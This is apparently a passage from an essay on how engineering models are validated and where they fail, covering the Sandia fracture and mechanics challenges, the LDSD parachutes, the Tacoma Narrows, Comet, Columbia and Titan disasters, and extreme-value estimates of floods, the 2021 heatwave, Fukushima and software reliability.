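The exercise is better evidence of how much the groups disagreed than of how wrong they were. The organisers had a hidden "truth model", but Hu did not grade the answers against it and said there was no "right" answer. Hu also admitted that the problem lacked focus, and the groups spent different amounts of time on it. Still, groups A and D can't both be right, and a company that hired only one of them would not have known how much its answer depended on which group it hired.

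### Predicting how metal tears

The Sandia Fracture Challenges had clearer answers because the organisers broke real parts. In 2012, thirteen teams had four months to predict how a small steel plate with a notch and three holes would tear when pulled apart. Nobody had tested this shape before. The teams received drawings of the plate and the results of standard strength and toughness tests on the same steel, which is about as much information as engineers in industry normally have. Sandia ran its own experiments only after issuing the challenge, so the experimenters didn't know the answer either.

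Boyce and colleagues saw a striking lack of consistency between the research groups' predictions. *Lessons Learned from the Sandia Fracture Challenges* (Boyce, 2019) later reported that about two-thirds of the teams could predict how the metal would stretch and harden, but they didn't agree on how to model the failure itself.

The crack could run from the notch straight to one of the holes and on to the far edge, or detour through another hole on the way. Three laboratories tore 16 plates, and 12 of the cracks took the detour. Measurements of 13 plates suggest that small manufacturing errors affected the route. The drawings allowed an error of only 0.05 millimetres in each dimension, and in ten plates the relative distances from the notch to the two holes were outside the permitted tolerance. All ten cracked along the detour, while the other three cracked along the direct route. The way the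 laboratories gripped the plates may also have contributed. No team had allowed for manufacturing errors, so even one that modelled the drawing perfectly might have predicted the direct route and been wrong about most of the plates.

The second challenge, in 2014, used a titanium alloy part, which the laboratories pulled at two speeds, one a thousand times faster than the other. Boyce, Sanborn and colleagues compared 14 blind predictions. Over half of the teams accurately predicted the part's behaviour up to the greatest force it could bear, but many went wrong after that, as the metal thinned and cracked.

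Boyce traces the errors to particular choices. About half of the teams modeled the part as too stiff, sometimes by a factor of two, and those who treated the pins holding it as fixed tended to make this mistake. At the higher speed, the metal heated by more than 60 degrees Celsius as it stretched, which softened it, and many teams left out this effect. One team added up the wrong forces. Predictions tended to be better if the team had calibrated its fracture rule on shear tests, in which one part of the metal slides past another, as well as on tests that pulled the metal apart.

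*The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that predictions had generally improved by the third challenge, in 2017. The part was 3D-printed steel with internal chambers. All 21 teams correctly predicted where the crack would start and which way it would usually go, but only two teams' main predictions of force and stretching stayed within the bounds the organisers had drawn from 19 tests. Twelve teams gave uncertainty ranges, which varied from too narrow to too wide.

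One of the two successful teams had carefully modelled how the metal behaves after it begins to thin. It had no data on how fracture depends on the type of loading, so it relied on past experience and chose a simple rule that the metal breaks at a fixed strain. The other team had improved its software after the second challenge and spent about 700 hours on the problem. With 21 entries, one or two might succeed partly by luck, so these details only suggest why the teams did well. The first team's result does show that success didn't require a more elaborate fracture rule.

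In the fourth challenge, five teams within Sandia predicted how fast a falling punch had to move to pierce an aluminium structure. *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first set of calibration tests mostly pulled the metal apart, whereas the punch made it fail in shear. The best blind predictions of the critical speed were wrong by about 20 to 30 per cent, and every team underestimated the extent of the damage. One team later reduced its error to 3 per cent, after the organisers had compared the predictions with the experiments.

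These results fit Oliver and colleagues' argument that a new shape is less of a problem than a new use of an embedded model. In the third challenge, the teams could apply lessons from stretching notched samples to a very different part. In the fourth, their fracture rules had to work under a type of loading that the calibration tests had hardly covered, and the best predictions were less accurate than the best in earlier challenges.

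### The bolts and the beam

A model can also predict the quantity its makers care about fairly well but miss another failure in the same structure. In the 2023 Sandia Mechanics Challenge, six bolts held an aluminium beam to a block, and a machine subjected the assembly to 19 increasingly severe shocks, which changed its velocity by between 43 and 128 feet per second. Participants had to predict when the first bolt would break, when all six would break, and whether anything else would fail.

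*Probabilistic Predictions for Fastener Failure in the Sandia Mechanics Challenge* (Mersch, Romero and Corona, 2025) describes a Sandia team's attempt, which focused on the bolts. The team fitted its bolt model separately to each of 18 laboratory tests, then ran the simulation with different combinations of the fitted bolts to see how much the results varied. It predicted that the first bolt would break at about 80 feet per second and that all six would have broken by 106. In the experiments, the bolts held until about 100 feet per second, and most failures came at around 110 to 115. The prediction for the first bolt was at least a fifth too low, an error on the safe side, and the prediction for all six was close.

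The team had also predicted that the beam would bend permanently without breaking. It cracked in nearly every test, and at about 80 feet per second and above, some cracks went all the way through. The beam and the bolts also affected each other. In three tests all six bolts broke and the beam survived, and in another three only some bolts broke and the beam failed completely. The simulation had shown the bolts failing one after another from the top down, and the team suspected that this was wrong partly because the simulated beam couldn't crack.

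The team knew before seeing the results that it hadn't calibrated the aluminium properly. When it corrected the calibration afterwards, the simulation produced both partial and complete cracks, although they spread too slowly. The team could therefore have included the necessary physics, but it was short of time and money and considered the bolts more important.

### Parachutes for Mars

NASA can't rehearse a whole Mars landing on Earth, because Mars has weaker gravity and much thinner air. Engineers instead test the parts separately and combine them in a simulation. In 2012, the Curiosity rover's parachute opened at supersonic speed, and the rover landed safely. Perseverance did the same in 2021.

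A safe landing is a demanding test, because one badly wrong prediction could destroy the rover. But it doesn't show how accurate the simulation was, since the safety margins may have absorbed a large error. To find out, engineers reconstruct the flight from the spacecraft's measurements and compare it with the simulation. Davis, Muppidi and colleagues did this for the test vehicle of NASA's Low-Density Supersonic Decelerator (LDSD), a project to develop larger brakes and parachutes for Mars. They used the comparison to discuss changes to their aerodynamic models.

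The project's parachutes failed in both tests, which NASA ran high above the Pacific, where the thin air resembles that of Mars. *LDSD Chute* (2014), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the project, shows the first parachute floating torn in the sea after the flight of 28 June 2014. SpaceNews reported that it ripped very early, while it was still opening.

NASA redesigned the parachute and tried again on 8 June 2015. A balloon lifted the vehicle to about 120,000 feet, and a rocket carried it to 180,000 feet. The new parachute was 100 feet wide, with more than twice the area of Curiosity's, and JPL's *NASA's LDSD Project Completes Second Experimental Test Flight* calls it the largest supersonic parachute ever flown. CBS News reported that it opened fully or nearly so and briefly produced about 80,000 pounds of drag before it tore apart. The redesign got the parachute past the stage at which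 the first one failed, but the new one failed at a later stage.

Curiosity's parachute was of a type that NASA had used on Mars since the Viking landers, whereas the LDSD parachutes had new shapes and were much larger. Two flights can't show which of these changes mattered, and later simulations haven't settled it either. In *Wall-Modeled Large-Eddy Simulation of Supersonic Parachute Inflation*, Cadieux and Barad (2024) write that investigators couldn't confidently explain the LDSD failures even afterwards, and that engineers still can't reliably predict how a new type of parachute will perform or fail without flight tests. Cadieux and Barad are trying to make such predictions reliable by simulating the airflow and the flexing fabric together.

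### What engineering validation achieves at best

At its best, validation gives a decision-maker an estimate of a specific quantity with a realistic range around it. In an example from Oberkampf's 2007 talk, the quantity is a surface's temperature after 1,000 seconds of heating, and the allowance for the model's measured error is ±24°C.

If the simulation includes the processes that determine the outcome, engineers can cover the remaining error with a safety margin. Suppose a panel has to withstand a punch moving at 10 metres per second, and the simulation may overestimate the speed needed to pierce it by 30 per cent. The engineer should approve the panel only if the simulated piercing speed is at least 13 metres per second. But a margin protects against only one kind of failure, so the beam would still have cracked if the Sandia team had specified bolts twice as strong.

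Choosing the margin also takes judgement. Romero knew of many well-funded validation projects, but none in which anyone could rigorously trace the required accuracy to the application's needs. Researchers have paid more attention to methods than to the decisions that depend on them. In three years of abstracts from the main American symposium on the subject, Hu counted the word "model" 507 times, "decision" 22 times and "risk" four times.

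Engineering owes much of its success to correcting models after they fail. The fracture teams learned to include shear tests, and the bolt team improved its aluminium model after seeing the cracks. This works when failures do little harm, are visible and happen soon enough to learn from. NASA could lose two parachutes over the Pacific without endangering a mission. But an error in the model of a nuclear-waste repository may not show for thousands of years, when it would be too late to redesign the repository.

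## Whether missing physics can be noticed in advance

Oliver and colleagues admit that their procedure can miss a phenomenon nobody has recognised. But engineers may also leave out a phenomenon they know about, because they think it is unimportant or believe their tests have ruled it out. Disaster inquiries help distinguish these cases because investigators find out what the designers calculated, tested and knew.

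### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had been open for four months when a wind of about 40 miles per hour destroyed it on 7 November 1940. According to STRUCTURE magazine, its designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a wind that fast would have pushed about nine times as hard.

The designer, Leon Moisseiff, relied on deflection theory, in which the weight of a suspension bridge helps to hold the roadway steady under traffic. Deep trusses added little useful stiffness according to this theory, so he chose shallow girders, which mainly had to resist sideways wind. Engineers had already used the theory for the Manhattan Bridge and others, but the Tacoma bridge was far more slender. According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, an old rule of thumb limited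 the span to 150 times the depth of the stiffening. An earlier plan for Tacoma, with trusses 25 feet deep, had a ratio of 112. Moisseiff's design had girders 8 feet deep and a main span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 350. The state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency paying for most of the bridge sided with Moisseiff.

The calculation left out how the deck's own movement changes the force of the wind on it. When the deck twists, it meets the wind at a new angle, and in a fast enough wind the changed force adds to the motion. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this with an equation of the form

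*y*″ + (*b* − *a*)*y*′ + *ω*²*y* = 0

Here *y* is the deck's displacement, *y*′ its speed and *y*″ its acceleration. *ω* sets the frequency of the swing, and *b* is the damping that makes it die away in still air. *a* measures the push that the wind adds because the deck is moving, and it rises with wind speed. The swings shrink if *a* is smaller than *b* and grow in proportion to e^((*a* − *b*)*t*/2) if it is larger. If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.02 per second, they double in size about every 69 seconds. A steady load only shifts the position around which the deck swings, so a calculation of steady loads cannot reveal this growth, however large its safety margin.

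Many physics textbooks instead describe the collapse as simple resonance, in which the wind happened to push at the bridge's natural frequency. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* traces the correction largely to a 1991 article by Billah and Scanlan. The timing doesn't fit the textbook account, because Irvine (2009) gives a calculated rate of about one a second for the whirls of air that a deck of this shape sheds, while the bridge twisted once every five seconds. In self-excited motion, the bridge's own movement sets the timing, so the wind doesn't need a matching rhythm.

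*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff's 1941 report to the federal government, blamed the "random action of turbulent wind". The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes this as only a partial answer. Irvine points out that random gusts would be unlikely to drive such a regular motion.

But engineers could have seen that something was wrong without having the right theory. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since the early nineteenth century, including one at Dryburgh in Scotland in 1818 and one at Wheeling, then in Virginia, in 1854. The Tacoma deck moved visibly in the wind from the start, though according to The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, people did not think the motion threatened the structure. A calculation of steady loads can't predict that a deck will keep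 swinging in a moderate wind, so the motion was evidence that the calculation had left something out.

### The Comet airliner

De Havilland knew that it was designing the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, for unfamiliar conditions. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference between the inside and outside of its cabin was about 50 per cent greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland therefore decided to test every part of the cabin thoroughly. The rules required the cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed it for two and a half times that pressure and tested it to twice.

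The company believed that a cabin which survived double pressure undamaged would also survive thousands of ordinary flights, and Britain's Air Registration Board agreed. They were wrong because of fatigue, in which a crack grows under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. Engineers had known about fatigue for a century. In 1843 William Rankine presented a paper on the unexpected breaking of railway axles, as American Scientist recounts, and by 1951 aircraft designers were testing wings for fatigue. They began to worry about cabins only around mid-1952, after the Comet had entered service.

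De Havilland responded in 1953 by repeatedly applying the working pressure to a front section of the cabin. The metal cracked at the corner of a window, but only after 18,000 applications, and the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets while a committee looked for the cause. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 loadings removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March, and on 8 April a second one, with 900 pressurised flights, crashed near Naples.

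The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real. From measurements near the other windows, the investigators estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the metal, about two-thirds of the stress that would break the metal. De Havilland had calculated 28,000. The inquiry's expert assessors warned against comparing the two figures directly, because de Havilland's was an average over two or three inches. But a fatigue crack starts where the stress is highest, so the average was the wrong quantity of interest.

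The assessors also explained, at least in part, why the company's test section had lasted six times as long. De Havilland had earlier used the same section for strength tests and had twice pressurised it to double the working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points, such as the window corners, which reduced the stress there when the working pressure was later applied. The strength tests had therefore lengthened the section's fatigue life, and no airliner in service had been through them.

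De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, knew that overloading might have this effect, but thought 18,000 loadings gave a large enough margin to allow for it. The inquiry found this reasonable, given what people knew at the time, and blamed nobody. It also heard that nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine. If cabins varied that much, then even without the overloading, one might last 18,000 flights and another 2,000, which is a fifth of the planned life.

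A specimen's history, like the surface of the softball, is a condition that engineers can easily leave off the chart. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a 1956 change to the British rules required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

### Columbia and the Crater model

De Havilland thought its test represented the real aircraft, but the engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia knew they were using their model far outside the conditions it had been tested under.

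About 81 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. To estimate the damage to the tiles that protected the wing from heat, Boeing's engineers used Crater, an equation that began as a way of predicting damage from tiny meteoroids. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it in full. Leaving out the factors for the density of the foam and the density and strength of the tile, the depth of the damage is

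*p* ∝ *d* · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3)

*L* and *d* are the foam's length and diameter, *V* is the speed at which it moves straight into the surface, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating.

Engineers had tested Crater with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. In one estimate, they assumed that the block measured 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the largest piece tested. The Board later put it at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest piece. Parker, Chao and colleagues wrote in their slides of 23 January, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (2003), that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database".

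The slides also show how much the result depended on *V*₀. Tests gave 208 feet per second for a 3-cubic-inch piece, but for the block the engineers used 33, which no laboratory test had checked. At one location they considered, the block would have struck at 720 feet per second and an angle of 13 degrees, so its speed perpendicular to the surface would have been 162 feet per second. At that speed, it wouldn't have broken the coating if *V*₀ was 208, but would have gone deep into the tile if *V*₀ was 33.

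At that place Crater predicted damage 4.7 inches deep in a tile less than 3 inches thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests with small pieces, and because the equation ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone all the way through.

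Both reasons were true of the tests, but applying the first to a block hundreds of times larger was an extrapolation, because nobody had measured whether Crater still overestimated the damage at that size. The engineers used the test errors only to discount the predicted damage, whereas Roy and Oberkampf would have used them to widen the predicted range in both directions.

But the fatal damage was to the carbon panels along the wing's front edge. For these panels, the engineers had a similar equation that others had fitted to tests with small pieces of ice in 1984. It implied that a block hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through the panel, and one of the paths they calculated had it hitting at 21 degrees. Because foam is softer and lighter than ice, they judged that the panel would hold, but they had no tests of foam on these panels. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February,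 killing its seven astronauts. In July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a panel and made a hole 16 inches across, which surprised even the testers, according to the journalist Graham Warwick.

NASA had not tested larger debris because it didn't believe any could hit the shuttle. But foam from the same part of the tank had already damaged tiles on an earlier flight. Two missions before Columbia's, a piece had dented equipment on a booster. Engineers estimated that piece at 4 by 5 by 12 inches, 80 times the tested volume.

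The engineers also wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which could have provided a check that didn't depend on Crater. The Board counted three separate requests, but managers decided that the photographs were unnecessary. The manager who relayed the analysis mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but not that the block was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests.

### The Titan submersible

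The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, had made the hull from carbon fibre instead of the more usual steel alloy (Michigan Public, 2025). This also extended familiar practice, but the investigators found much simpler failings than those behind the Comet crashes.

Anyone can calculate the water pressure at the depth of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres, which is some 380 times atmospheric pressure. But it was not known how many dives the hull of OceanGate's Titan submersible would survive, given its design and flaws. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the hull contained several anomalies and didn't meet requirements for strength and durability. According to 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage*, it also found that OceanGate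 had not tested the vessel adequately and did not know how durable it was.

The Coast Guard's investigators reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* (2025) gives the main cause as OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance. The company neither had the hull certified nor investigated structural anomalies from earlier dives, according to PortNews. Storage between seasons had probably weakened the hull as well.

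The Coast Guard could not say for certain where the hull gave way. gCaptain reports two likely places, a glued joint near the front dome and the carbon fibre near the front end. This uncertainty hardly affects the verdict, because proper tests could have shown that the hull was wearing out, even if nobody could have predicted which part would fail first. Unlike De Havilland, which ran a fatigue test that misled it, OceanGate lacked tests that the rest of the industry expected, so better physics in a simulation would not have removed the main fault.

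### The bridge failures that seemed to come every 30 years

Engineers might hope to recognise the next dangerous omission from the pattern of earlier ones. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's 1977 study of 143 structural accidents. They found that engineers took a successful type of bridge and gradually made it longer or more slender, until an effect that had been too small to matter in the earlier bridges brought one down. The earlier bridges' success made designers more confident, although it could not show how the neglected effect would grow. Tacoma Narrows fits this pattern well.

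The American engineer Henry Petroski developed the idea in books and columns. Discover lists five bridge collapses in the pattern, about 30 years apart: the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and West Gate in Melbourne in 1970. Petroski suggested that each generation of engineers forgets how cautiously its predecessors introduced a new design.

Sibly's original research covered four types of large metal bridge that had "ended in dramatic collapses", as Petroski wrote in American Scientist. A study that starts from collapses can't show how often an extended design fails. The steel box girders of the 1960s, for example, led to the West Gate collapse, which killed 35 people, and to another in Wales that killed four. But Firth notes in *Learning from history* that most of the dozens of similar bridges did not fall down. If engineers extended a design 50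 times and two of the bridges collapsed, refusing every extension would have prevented both collapses, but it would also have kept 48 sound bridges from being built.

Every bridge calculation leaves out many small effects, and people learn which one mattered only after it has caused a collapse. The pattern therefore gives engineers a reason to look for a neglected effect but doesn't identify it.

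According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters*, Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000. That year, London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed alarmingly under its first crowds and had to close. An article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) counts this as a major failure that fits the pattern, although the bridge did not collapse. When a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". Neither bridge was cable-stayed. If a closure or a collapse seven years late can count as a success, the prediction is very hard to refute, and the 30-year interval deserves little weight.

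A broader survey supports the more modest part of the idea. The engineer Joachim Scheer studied a large collection of bridge failures and concluded that more detailed calculation could have prevented very few of them. In a review of Scheer's book, *Failed Bridges*, The Happy Pontist (2010) adds that the usual cause was rashness or a possibility nobody had considered in the calculations.

### Which dangers somebody could have recognised

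In each of the four disasters, somebody already knew about the general kind of danger, but this does not establish whether the available evidence could have revealed it.

| Disaster | What people already knew | What the existing evidence showed | What could have revealed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Wind had destroyed suspension bridges, but bridge designers had no good theory of the twisting | The load calculations looked safe, but the deck visibly moved | A flexible model in a wind tunnel |
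| Comet | Repeated loading cracks metal, and overloading can delay the cracks | The cabin test looked safe | Repeated loading of a complete, unused cabin |
| Columbia | Foam could damage the shuttle | Crater's output was alarming, but the tests covered only small pieces | Firing large blocks at the panels, or photographing the wing |
| Titan | Deep-sea hulls need tests of strength and durability | Earlier dives had left anomalies | The tests and inspections that were standard in the industry |

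No analysis of the existing test results could have established the danger to the Comet or Columbia, and repeating the same tests would not have helped. The engineers needed a different experiment, and to ask for one they had to suspect that their tests differed from real flights in a way that mattered.

Knowing about a phenomenon may not be enough to raise that suspicion. After the Elba crash, BOAC's committee listed six groups of possible causes, including structural fatigue and a sudden loss of cabin pressure. But it looked for fatigue mainly in the wing, and for cabin weaknesses mainly in the window panels. It ordered many modifications and still thought fire the most likely cause. Even with a wrecked aircraft to explain and both parts of the answer on its list, the committee did not connect the two. Designers who have no wreck to explain have a much longer list of possible failures to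 consider.

Disasters with good official reports may also make engineers look better informed than they usually are. Investigators have to identify a danger before they can say it was already known, and at Tacoma the explanation remained in dispute for decades. The Millennium Bridge comes closest to a case of a phenomenon outside everyone's experience. Its designers assumed that walkers push down on a bridge but not sideways, and the AISC article describes the sideways effect that dominated the bridge's response as "previously unobserved". If nobody had noticed the effect on earlier footbridges, records of those bridges would not have warned the designers, though a trial with a large enough crowd might have.

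Unexpected behaviour in service gave the most useful warnings. The Tacoma deck moved, foam had hit earlier shuttles, and Titan's earlier dives had produced anomalies. In each case people took the lack of a disaster so far as evidence of safety, when they could have checked whether what they saw was consistent with their model. A runtime monitor does this check automatically, but it would not have saved the Comet, because the cabin could look sound until shortly before it burst. People can also recognise the right phenomenon but underestimate how severe it can become. At Fukushima, the engineers had planned for a tsunami, but a much smaller one.

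## Whether rare extremes can be inferred beyond the record

Safety rules often concern events rarer than any that engineers have measured. A dam may have to survive a flood expected once in 1,000 years although the river gauge is only 50 years old, and an aircraft's control software may be required to average less than one failure per billion hours. Statisticians can estimate the chances of these events, but they have to extrapolate from data on more common ones.

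### From yearly maxima to a 1,000-year flood

When a probability curve is fitted to all the daily river heights, a tiny error in the curve can cause a large error in the estimated risk of a flood. If the river stays below the top of a wall on 99.99 per cent of days, and the days are independent, the chance of a flood in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 4 per cent. If the true figure is 99.95 per cent, the chance is about 17 per cent, although the two curves look almost the same on ordinary days.

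Extreme value theory avoids this by using only the highest value in each block of time, such as a year. Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 showed that if the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the blocks get longer, that shape must belong to one family. For most distributions that scientists use for daily values, the maxima do settle into a shape in this family.

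The reason is that a maximum of maxima is still a maximum. The highest river level in a century is the highest of its ten decade maxima. So if the decade maxima have already settled into their final shape, taking the largest of ten must give the same shape again, only shifted and stretched. Very few curves have this property, and a single formula, the generalised extreme value distribution, covers them all:

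*G*(*x*) = exp{−[1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)}

*G*(*x*) is the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than *x*. The location *μ* sets where the typical maxima lie, and the scale *σ* sets how widely they spread. The shape *ξ* controls the tail:

- If *ξ* is negative, the distribution has an upper bound at *μ* − *σ*/*ξ*, and anything higher is impossible.
- If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)). There is no upper bound, but far out in the tail each extra metre divides the chance of a flood by the same factor.
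- If *ξ* is positive, the chance falls more slowly than that, so enormous events remain possible.

The return level for *T* years is the height that the river exceeds with a probability of 1/*T* in any one year. Setting *G* equal to 1 − 1/*T* and solving for the height gives

*z_T* = *μ* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × [(−ln(1 − 1/*T*))^(−*ξ*) − 1]

A 1,000-year flood can come at any time. A dam that stands for 50 years has about a 5 per cent chance of being hit by one.

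The theory gives the family of curves, but engineers have to estimate the parameters *μ*, *σ* and *ξ* from the record, and a short record contains little information about *ξ*.

### Two curves for the same 50 years

Suppose a gauge has recorded the highest river level in each of 50 years. One engineer fits a curve with *μ* = 5.0 metres, *σ* = 1.0 and *ξ* = −0.1, and another fits one with *μ* = 4.9, *σ* = 0.9 and *ξ* = 0.1. The table compares this invented record with the number of years expected under each curve.

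| Highest level in the year | Years in the record | Expected if *ξ* = −0.1 | Expected if *ξ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 metres | 3 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 to 5 metres | 16 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| 5 to 6 metres | 16 | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| 6 to 7 metres | 9 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 7 to 8 metres | 4 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Above 8 metres | 2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Grouped in this way, the record is almost exactly as probable under one curve as under the other, so the engineers can't use it to choose between them. But the return levels soon separate:

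| Return period | Level if *ξ* = −0.1 | Level if *ξ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.0 metres | 7.2 metres |
| 50 years | 8.2 metres | 9.2 metres |
| 100 years | 8.7 metres | 10.2 metres |
| 1,000 years | 10.0 metres | 13.9 metres |
| 10,000 years | 11.0 metres | 18.5 metres |

A town that trusted the first curve might build a 10-metre wall and expect the river to overtop it once in 1,000 years. If the second curve is right, the river will overtop it about once in 90 years. The first curve also implies that the river can never rise above 15 metres, but that limit comes from the sign of a poorly known parameter, not from anything about the valley.

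### A heatwave above the upper bound

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada exceeded a limit of this kind. Lytton, in British Columbia, reached 49.6 degrees Celsius, a Canadian record. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged the daily maximum temperature over the area around Seattle, Portland and Vancouver and took the highest value in each year. In 2021 it was 39.7 degrees, and the previous record was 34.0.

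A generalised extreme value distribution whose location parameter rises with global temperature, to allow for climate change, fitted the years up to 2020 very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which implied an upper bound of 35.5 ± 1.3 degrees. The heatwave exceeded that bound by 4.2 degrees, more than three times the stated margin of error.

The researchers tried three ways of handling the new observation:

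| Treatment of 2021 | Shape parameter | Estimated return period |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | About −0.4 | None, because the event is impossible |
| Leave it out, but reject any curve whose bound is below 39.7 degrees | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Include it | Between −0.5 and 0 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

The second curve fits the earlier years noticeably worse than the first. Philip and colleagues found none of the three fully satisfying but used the third and combined it with climate models. They concluded that without human-caused warming the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer and about 2 degrees cooler. They are more confident in the general conclusion about human influence than in the figure of 1,000 years, which depends on a single extraordinary summer.

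They also asked whether the event was just bad luck. The heat covered about 1.5 per cent of the world's land, so a similar heatwave could have happened in any of some 60 areas of that size. If each area has one every 1,000 years, the world should have one roughly every 15 years. People study the place where it happened, which makes the event look more unusual than it is. Alternatively, conditions such as dry soil may have amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier heatwaves. The event would then belong to a different statistical population, and a curve fitted to earlier summers could not be used to estimate its probability.

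Later work supports parts of both explanations. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) reports that the difficulty also arises at individual weather stations. Curves fitted to earlier years had upper bounds below the 2021 temperatures, and at many stations, curves refitted with 2021 included did not describe the data adequately. The paper instead analyses the stations together and models how their extremes coincide, which provides more information about the tail than any single station can. But this analysis came after the heatwave, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

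The physical causes of the 2021 heatwave were mostly familiar from past heatwaves, but several were exceptionally strong. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) lists a strong ridge of high pressure, reinforced by heat released in a storm over the Pacific, along with clear skies near the longest day of the year, sinking air, and winds that kept the cool sea air away. Philip and colleagues found that the circulation pattern was fairly ordinary, and that the preceding months had been dry but not extremely so.

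Weather services in both countries warned people in time. Forecasters measure the current atmosphere and use the laws of physics to calculate the weather a few days ahead, so they don't need a similar heatwave in the record. AI weather models learn from past weather, so they may forecast record temperatures poorly. A city also can't use these short-term forecasts to estimate how often to expect such heat over the next century.

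### The tsunami at Fukushima

The planners of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant relied on a record that was too short, although they didn't fit an extreme value distribution to it. They designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port. The owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high. The water rose over the ground where the reactor buildings stood, 10 metres above the sea, and flooded the emergency generators. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

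Geologists had found traces of much older waves. The Jogan tsunami of 869 carried sand kilometres inland across the Sendai plain, north of the plant. Researchers reported in 2001 that the plain held three such layers of sand from the past 3,000 years. They estimated that large tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years, and more than 1,100 years had passed since the last one. If such a wave comes once every 1,000 years on average, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one, which is very high for a nuclear accident.

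Sand left by the Jogan tsunami shows how far the water came at Sendai but not how high a similar tsunami would rise at Fukushima. When TEPCO simulated the Jogan tsunami in 2008, it calculated a height of about 9 metres at the plant, well above the design level but below the ground on which the reactors stood. Another calculation that year produced heights of up to 15.7 metres. It assumed that an earthquake like one that had struck farther north in 1896 could also happen off Fukushima, as a government panel had warned in 2002. TEPCO asked for further study and had not strengthened the plant against such a wave by 2011.

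The old deposits therefore showed that the design level was too low, but the more accurate figure came from asking which other parts of the fault could produce a great earthquake. TEPCO could have acted on either result without knowing the exact probability, for example by moving some generators to higher ground.

### Three billion hours without a failure

A new computer system has no past failures to study, but engineers can run it and count how often it fails. The rule for a world model's per-step error *ε* applies here too. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the hourly failure rate is below 3/*n*. The 3 arises because a system with an hourly failure probability of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of running for *n* hours without failing, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3.

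Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, use a related calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators and customers may require a system to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that barely met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid testing for that long.

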